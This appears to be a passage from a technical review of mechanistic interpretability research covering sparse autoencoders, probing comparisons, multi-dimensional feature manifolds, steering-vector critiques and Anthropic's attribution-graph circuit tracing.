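Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption. They put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries, such as the first thousand latents, the first ten thousand and the full set, to each reconstruct the activation on its own. The loss is the sum of their errors. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with L" but none for "lion". On "lion", this dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the L latent is inactive, but only 1 if it is active at strength 1. Including the small dictionary's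 error in the loss therefore keeps the general latent active even when a more specific one is available later in the order.

Smith and colleagues saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign that researchers can fix such faults one by one. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, but they still list as an open question whether it resolves splitting.

### What the dictionary leaves out

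No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and much of the error has structure rather than being random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear functions to predict the error from the original activation. These predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding latents doesn't necessarily recover what is missing. Searching more carefully for the best latent activations barely reduced the part of the error that the linear functions couldn't predict. Using the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced it more.

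Some of the information that SAE reconstructions lose is useful. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes for harmful intent on original activations and on their SAE reconstructions. The probes trained on reconstructions had test scores 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

An accurate reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right directions. The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, as many as there were directions. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3), while the plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

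When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Fitting twenty features at once into 100 dimensions makes the test demanding, but TopK's success in the simpler version shows that the task was possible. An older method beat its successors on this test, which complicates the claim that each variant improved on the last.

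### Dictionaries that change from run to run

SAE training starts from random weights, which affect which latents it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% appeared in only one of nine training runs.

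Many of the unshared latents had explanations that predicted well when they would activate, so any single run misses some meaningful latents. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

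Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that don't reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the others. The average was about 75%. Most latents had a match in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

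Stable latents contribute more than unstable ones to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions of the next token. Gerasimov and colleagues removed each kind from the reconstruction separately, and removing unstable latents did far less damage, even though they removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

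The unstable latents of different runs cover much the same region of activation space. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional space with its three axes, while another uses three perpendicular directions that include the diagonal (1, 1, 1)/√3. The diagonal has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each axis, so it counts as unmatched even though both runs describe the same space. This suggests that the region is real and that many differences between runs come from how they divide it.

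The finding also suggests a way to make SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that recurred most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and was more stable. However, the method requires several training runs instead of one. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger models and dictionaries, so the 75% figure may be optimistic for the models that people most want to understand.

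### Sensible latents from random weights

Researchers often defend an SAE by showing that its latents are interpretable. Typically, one language model writes an explanation of a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the explanation to predict which new texts will activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. The SAEs' latents also received plausible explanations. This can happen because a random network's activations still depend on the words in its input. A latent that responds to one word is easy to explain, whether or not the network does anything with that word.

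Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on trained models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when a single latent had to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on edits that should change one fact about a city and leave others alone.

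The soft-frozen version is less random than it seems, however. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. The strictly frozen SAEs fell further behind, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. Those with frozen decoders scored 0.57–0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72–0.74. Training therefore does find something, but in at least one setting a frozen decoder matched a trained one at detecting concepts with a single latent, with both scoring 0.70. This suggests that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit a given concept by luck.

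The MLP neurons already in the model can also serve as a baseline, with no additional training. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared them with SAEs from several open suites and found only a small difference in interpretability.

### SAE probes against simple probes

Because of these doubts, several groups asked whether SAEs help with a practical task. Detecting concepts seemed promising because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that can use all the numbers in an activation, especially when data is scarce or poor.

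*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents with methods that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly. The comparison covered 113 classification tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to recognising logical entailment. For each task, the researchers took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

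Kantamneni and colleagues compared results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. They selected a method for each task using validation data and then scored it on a separate test set, to avoid favouring SAEs by trying many and reporting the best. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

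The SAE option brought no average gain under harder conditions either, when the researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. When they flipped up to half of the labels, ordinary logistic regression did at least as well as the one SAE probe they tested. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language, SAE probes often generalised worse. A probe for the phrase "living room" shows how this can happen. One of its eight latents responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved the AUC on the unfamiliar prompts by 0.024.

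*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but "the improvements would disappear" once the researchers found a stronger simple method. For example, taking each latent's highest activation over the whole text can help an SAE probe detect concepts spread over many tokens, but SAE probes had no advantage over probes that use attention to choose among the tokens.

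In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on one task of practical value, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals, and tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using the best single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

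Because the simple method was almost perfect on this task, the test could not have shown an advantage for the SAE. The SAE could still have matched the simple method, but it did worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, or that harmful intent may be a mixture of too many concepts for any small set of latents to express. This result, together with other groups' negative results, led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

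### Finding what nobody thought to label

These tests all began with a labelled concept, so a probe could be trained without an SAE. Defenders of SAEs can concede that probes are enough to detect known concepts and still argue that dictionaries are for discovery, showing researchers what a model represents before anyone has decided what to look for.

Smith and colleagues found an example in their own experiment. When they looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The SAE therefore probably contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result on unfamiliar prompts, even though the probe outperformed it.

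Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes, including a latent that helped reveal wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But they could get comparable insights by running a simple probe over a large body of text and reading the passages it scored highest. An SAE is convenient but not necessary for this kind of discovery, although the probe needs a labelled dataset to start from.

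*Qwen-Scope* makes the most ambitious case for dictionaries in 2026. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the latents by their activation on the faulty answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. They also propose comparing benchmarks by the latents their questions activate, which doesn't require scoring any models. Two benchmarks that activate largely the same latents probably test the same abilities. The Chinese example is a single case, and it includes no comparison with a simpler method. Anyone who saw the Chinese text could also have guessed the concept and fit a probe for it. An example in which the faulty output didn't hint at the concept would be more convincing evidence that dictionaries help with discovery.

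*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority for the Gemma Scope team, which released the new suite anyway. McDougall and colleagues hope others will use it to debug strange behaviour and search for hidden goals, and express less interest in new SAE designs.

In such a search, an investigator can tolerate a latent that splits a concept or would not reappear in another training run, as long as it suggests a hypothesis that other methods can check. Missing features are more serious, because most SAEs recovered almost only the most common features in the artificial data, and the behaviours an investigator most wants to discover may be very rare in the SAE's training text.

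## Structures that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of single directions. Some features don't fit this description because their values have an order, such as a cycle, that one direction cannot capture. Their activations lie on a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold, inside a small subspace.

### The ring of weekdays

Place the seven days on a circle of radius one, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. Friday is then at 205.7 degrees. "Three days later" is a turn of 3 × 51.4 ≈ 154.3 degrees, and 205.7 + 154.3 = 360, which brings us back to Monday. In coordinates, this turn moves a point (x, y) to

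(−0.901x − 0.434y, 0.434x − 0.901y)

Friday is at (−0.901, −0.434), and the formula moves it to (1, 0), which is Monday. The same rotation works from any starting day, but no fixed vector can be added to every day to get the same result. For example, the vector from Friday to Monday is (1.901, 0.434). Adding it to Monday should give Thursday, but it gives (2.901, 0.434), which is far outside the circle.

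*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) says a feature needs several dimensions if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like directions for different dog breeds. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers score how close a feature comes to each. The ring formed by the days of the week comes close to neither. A day's horizontal position leaves at most two possibilities for its vertical position, so the two are not independent. No straight line passes through more than two of the seven days, whereas one would pass through at least four if the two parts were never active together.

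### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

An SAE's L1 penalty favours a separate latent for each day of the week, as it did for each feature in the triangle example. The resulting dictionary does not record that the seven latents form a cycle.

If a feature can take any position on a circle and only one latent is active at a time, no finite number of latents can reconstruct it exactly. With *n* evenly spaced latents, the largest reconstruction error is sin(180°/n), which is 0.43 for seven latents, 0.16 for 20 and 0.08 for 40. A larger dictionary can always reduce the error by dividing the same circle into smaller pieces, so the number of latents can be much larger than the number of features.

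SAE latents for neighbouring points on a curve have similar directions. Engels and colleagues used this to search for multi-dimensional features without labels. They grouped an SAE's decoder directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations using only the latents in one group at a time, and checked the shapes of the results. In GPT-2 they found rings for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which they scored among the top 28 of 1,000 groups. They also found rings for days and months in Mistral 7B. They could not tell why they found so few other interpretable shapes. There may not be many, most may need more than two dimensions, or the grouping may miss them.

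Other methods start from a concept whose values are already known, such as the day of the week. A circular probe is a linear map trained to send each day's activations to that day's place on a circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead averages the activations for each day, fits a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and steers along it. Steering along the curve from Friday to Monday passes through Saturday and Sunday, and the output probabilities change smoothly. A straight line between the same two days would pass within 0.22 radii of the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

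### Does the model rotate the ring?

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their rings by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the rings but got only 8 and 10, so having a ring does not mean a model can calculate with it.

The researchers then patched the starting day by moving an activation to another day's place on the circle and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average. They measured how far the answer shifted toward the answer for the new day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. The plane found through the SAE worked better across layers than one fitted with a circular probe. Both planes came from layer 8 of Mistral, but at layer 6 the SAE plane still shifted the answer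 strongly, while the probe's plane had almost no effect.

These patches show that the models read the starting day from the ring, but not that they rotate it to get the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks, with internal features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits base-10 numbers, rather than every 12. If it treats days the same way, it computes "three days after Friday" as 5 + 3 = 8 and converts 8 to Monday. Rotation correctly describes how the days are laid out, but inferring the model's algorithm from that layout would probably give the wrong answer.

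### Is there anything between the days?

A smooth curve through the points for the seven days of the week passes through the positions between them, whether or not the model uses those positions. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. This suggested that the ring represents continuous time, with late Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday.

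In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between days on the ring represent times of day, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for the idea. Clock times moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them by similar amounts. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large push along an early–late direction outside the ring's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, which shows that the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

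When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at constant speed in layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28. The earlier manifold steering experiments also intervened that late, so their smooth results may only reflect how little processing remains between that layer and the word scores.

When a prompt was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed in line with one of the days rather than falling between them, but moved towards the centre of the ring. When the prompt favoured neither day, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty. In ordinary web text, the preceding words mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter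 within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii and left seven distinct clusters.

This is evidence against a continuous ring, but it supports the two properties that Olah considers essential to linear representation. Less certainty about a day shortens the vector and leaves its direction much the same, so scaling represents intensity. Context mostly adds a vector that doesn't depend on the day, so features compose by addition. Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic allows for multi-dimensional features like this. Each point on the curve defines a ray from zero, and the distance along the ray gives the intensity, so a probe for "Friday" can still use a single direction.

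The weekday result may not hold for other curves. Days are already separate categories, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also found that the scores of the weekday words account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

### A curve for counting characters

To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will break, even though it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a low-dimensional curve, where similar counts are close together. The researchers found that families of sparse features divide the curve into sections, and they compared these features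 to place cells, neurons in animal brains that each respond to a particular location.

Researchers can look for such a curve by labelling every token with the number of characters since the last line break. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which adopts Anthropic's set-up, does this for 1,000 web documents that had no line breaks, after wrapping them at 150 characters. Averaging the activations for each character count then gives a series of points that trace the curve, if there is one.

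The model also has to compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads "twist" the curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line. An attention head compares positions through dot products. If the count and the width were lengths along one direction, their dot product would be count × width, which would be of little help because it grows as the line gets longer.

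An example on a circle shows why twisting helps. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees, so a line width of 80 is at 160 degrees. A head turns the character count forward by 10 degrees, then takes its dot product with the line width. A count of 75 moves from 150 to 160 degrees and gives the maximum, 1. A count of 60 moves from 120 to 130 degrees and gives cos 30° ≈ 0.87. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain.

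The difference between 1 and 0.87 is small because the vectors to nearby points on a gentle curve are almost parallel. Olah suggested in 2024 that a model might bend a curve through extra dimensions to keep nearby values apart. In that case, a researcher who kept only the cleanest two-dimensional view and dismissed the rest as noise would discard part of the mechanism.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* provides causal evidence from a much smaller transformer, trained to predict line breaks in synthetic text. Ablating the subspace that holds the character count had no effect early in training but increasingly affected the task as the curve formed. The details may differ between models, though. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the Claude study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and disputes part of Anthropic's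 account.

### Hewitt's experiments

Rings and counting curves are compatible with addition and scaling, but John Hewitt of Columbia University argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that researchers shouldn't rely on those operations either. Hewitt used gradient descent to train steering vectors that make a language model perform particular tasks, such as giving answers with a negative sentiment. The training raised the likelihood of the desired responses and included a KL penalty, which limits how far the model's word probabilities move from a reference.

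In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered the model toward a different task at each of four strengths. This contradicts intensity as scaling, because lengthening the vector changed which task the model did instead of making it do more of the same. In the other experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task, but their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts composition as addition, because adding the vectors did not combine their effects.

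These results concern how a model responds to vectors that someone adds. The linear representation hypothesis is mainly about how a model represents features in ordinary text, and it can be true even if the model does not respond linearly to vectors added from outside. Suppose a model chooses among its ordinary behaviour, with a score of 0, and four alternatives whose scores depend linearly on the steering strength α:

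α − 1, 2α − 3, 3α − 6, 4α − 10

The alternative with the highest score wins, which is the first at α = 1.5, the second at 2.5, the third at 3.5 and the fourth at 4.5. One vector therefore produces four behaviours as α changes, even though each score is linear in α.

Adding two vectors together can also produce an effect that neither produces alone. Suppose three feature directions are unit vectors, with P and Q 60 degrees to either side of R, and the model acts on a feature only when its reading exceeds 0.6. Adding P gives readings of 1 for P, 0.5 for R and −0.5 for Q, so the model acts only on P. Likewise, adding Q makes it act only on Q. But P + Q equals R, so adding both gives readings of 0.5 for P, 0.5 for Q and 1 for R, and the model acts only on R. A training procedure free to choose its vectors could find such combinations.

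These examples show that Hewitt's results are compatible with linear representations, but not that his models work this way. The first example also requires the behaviours to be mutually exclusive, but an answer can easily be negative and show another behaviour too.

One objection to trained vectors is that they are unnatural and do not correspond to anything the model represents. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call a difference of means or an SAE direction more natural, especially since trained vectors often steer better. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define it formally. One could call an intervention natural if the resulting activation resembles those the model produces on real text. Gupta and colleagues use low sensitivity to small changes as a sign of this resemblance, but caution that it may not be reliable. Under this definition, a vector's origin would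 not determine whether the intervention is natural. Even adding a difference of means could be unnatural if it changed the activation's length too much. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes this criticism of ordinary steering.

Other work also suggests that successful steering is weak evidence of what a vector represents. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports 1,558 mutually perpendicular vectors, out of a possible 2,048, that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models and five traits, and likewise found that vectors pointing in different directions could have the same effect on behaviour. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into SAE latents, and the latent matching the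 concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Errors in the SAE may partly explain this result, since dictionaries can be unreliable.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) takes the more common view that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports" linear directions, and attributes some steering problems to superposition instead. Adding vectors often works in practice, as when Beaglehole and colleagues combined two concept vectors. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. His experiments mean that a steering vector tested at one strength could have a different effect at another strength, or when combined with a second vector. They do not undermine linear probes, which only read activations.

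## Tracing how features produce an output

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An SAE on one of its middle layers might show that latents for Texas and for capital cities are active on this prompt, but that would be consistent with two explanations. The model may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, in which case the Texas latent may have no effect on the answer. To tell which is right, researchers need to find out which latents influence which others, and how strongly.

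In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing how features produce an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. Most of the graph's nodes are latents, and its edges measure how much each node contributes to later ones.

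### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one place in the model but not the computation that connects them to activations elsewhere. This computation is hard to trace mostly because of the MLPs. Their neurons apply a non-linear function, so how an SAE latent before an MLP affects one after it depends on the rest of the MLP's input.

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP. It takes the MLP's input, computes a sparse code as an SAE does, and decodes that into a prediction of the MLP's output. Its only non-linear step is the threshold that determines whether each latent is active. If researchers hold attention fixed, everything between one latent's output and a later latent's threshold is linear, so they can calculate the first latent's effect on the second exactly.

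Training a separate transcoder for each layer creates a lot of duplication. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that models often keep a feature active through many layers, and that each layer's transcoder tends to learn it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this by letting a latent read at one layer and write to that layer and every later one:

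a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains the strengths of the latents that read from that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the whole chain with latents in layer 1. In two graphs for an analogy between capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

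Shorter paths are easier to read but can hide what the model does. If the original model's Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, a CLT graph will not show this reinforcement.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, because each latent needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with 32 layers, a CLT has about 16 times as many decoder weights as separate transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor, and one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. They found that CLTs still perform as well as or better than separate transcoders trained with the same compute, because CLTs need fewer latents.

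Anthropic's largest CLTs had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 latents were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

### Building the graph

The researchers first replaced the model's MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions. With this change, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

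The replacement model is a poor guide to the original when their outputs differ half the time, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt they study. They add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference between the prediction and the true output. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to each position) and the normalisation denominators. The adjusted model reproduces every activation and output score of the original on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

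The graph's nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a latent *s* to a later latent *t* is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of *s*. The weight w(s→t) adds up every linear path from the decoder vectors of *s* to the encoder vector of *t*, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

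Suppose a Texas latent has strength 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 0.5) at the next. A later "say Austin" latent at the same token has the encoder vector (0.8, 0.4). The two dot products are 0.8 and 0.6. They add up to a weight of 1.4, which is multiplied by the strength of 2 to give an edge of 2.8. If the Texas latent were at an earlier token, an attention head would have to move the information. A head that gave that token an attention weight of 0.5 and copied the vectors unchanged would make the edge 1.4.

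A latent's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. If "say Austin" receives 2.8 from Texas, 1.5 from "say a capital" and −0.6 from an error term, its input is 3.7. The graph therefore accounts for all of the input, although nobody can interpret the error term's part.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the edges' absolute values and scale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. In the resulting matrix A, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. The total influence over paths of every length is

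B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the score for "Austin" gets 60% of its input from "say Austin" and 40% directly from Texas, and "say Austin" gets half of its input from Texas and half from "say a capital". Texas then has an influence of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on the score, and "say a capital" has an influence of 0.3. By default, the researchers keep only the most influential nodes, enough to cover about 80% of the total influence on the output. This leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

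A person then reads what remains, labels the latents, and groups those that play the same role into *supernodes*. In a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them into one supernode because only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

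### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas latents activate Texas latents, and the latents for "capital" activate a group that promotes saying a capital city. Texas and "say a capital" both raise the score for "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group. The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so it supports both explanations, with a two-step inference and a shortcut both contributing to the answer.

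Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the "say a capital" latents mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" latents made it give answers that were not capitals.

The most informative test replaced Texas with another state. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". It would not have done so if it had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Other swaps also worked, but places that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

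Some parts of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The edges measure the direct effect of one latent on another, and the intervention changes the same vectors, so it confirms a direct effect almost automatically. The weakening of Texas is therefore weaker evidence than the change in the answer. The researchers also often had to set latents to a negative multiple of their normal strength, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly. They also generally tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

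### Mechanisms that the output does not show

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. One latent responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the final 9, the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give 92 by the same reasoning.

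The model needs such intermediate latents because a single threshold cannot detect a sum. A latent's input is the sum of a contribution from each number, so

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If the latent is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. So a latent that takes the two numbers directly as input cannot be active on every pair that adds up to 5 and no others.

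Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model can plan rhymes in advance. After a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Changing those latents at the line break changed the last word of the next line, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked the right latents.

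### How much the graphs leave out

These are successes selected from a larger number of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues judged, without a fixed standard, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per graph, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

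Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The *completeness score* is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from latents and tokens. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If a chain has three steps and 10% of the input at each step is error, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

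The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the answer came from error terms, even before pruning. Separate transcoders had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The errors probably matter more in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the CLT's reconstruction error was almost twice as large.

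Unusual text is even harder to analyze. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A safety investigator would especially want to understand prompts like this one.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer. These are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain a hallucination, a researcher has to find out why the latents for being unable to answer were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires guessing which prompts to compare.

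Feature splitting makes it difficult to generalise from one graph to the next. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. A graph can also misrepresent what happens inside the original model. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When the researchers disturbed the adjusted model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

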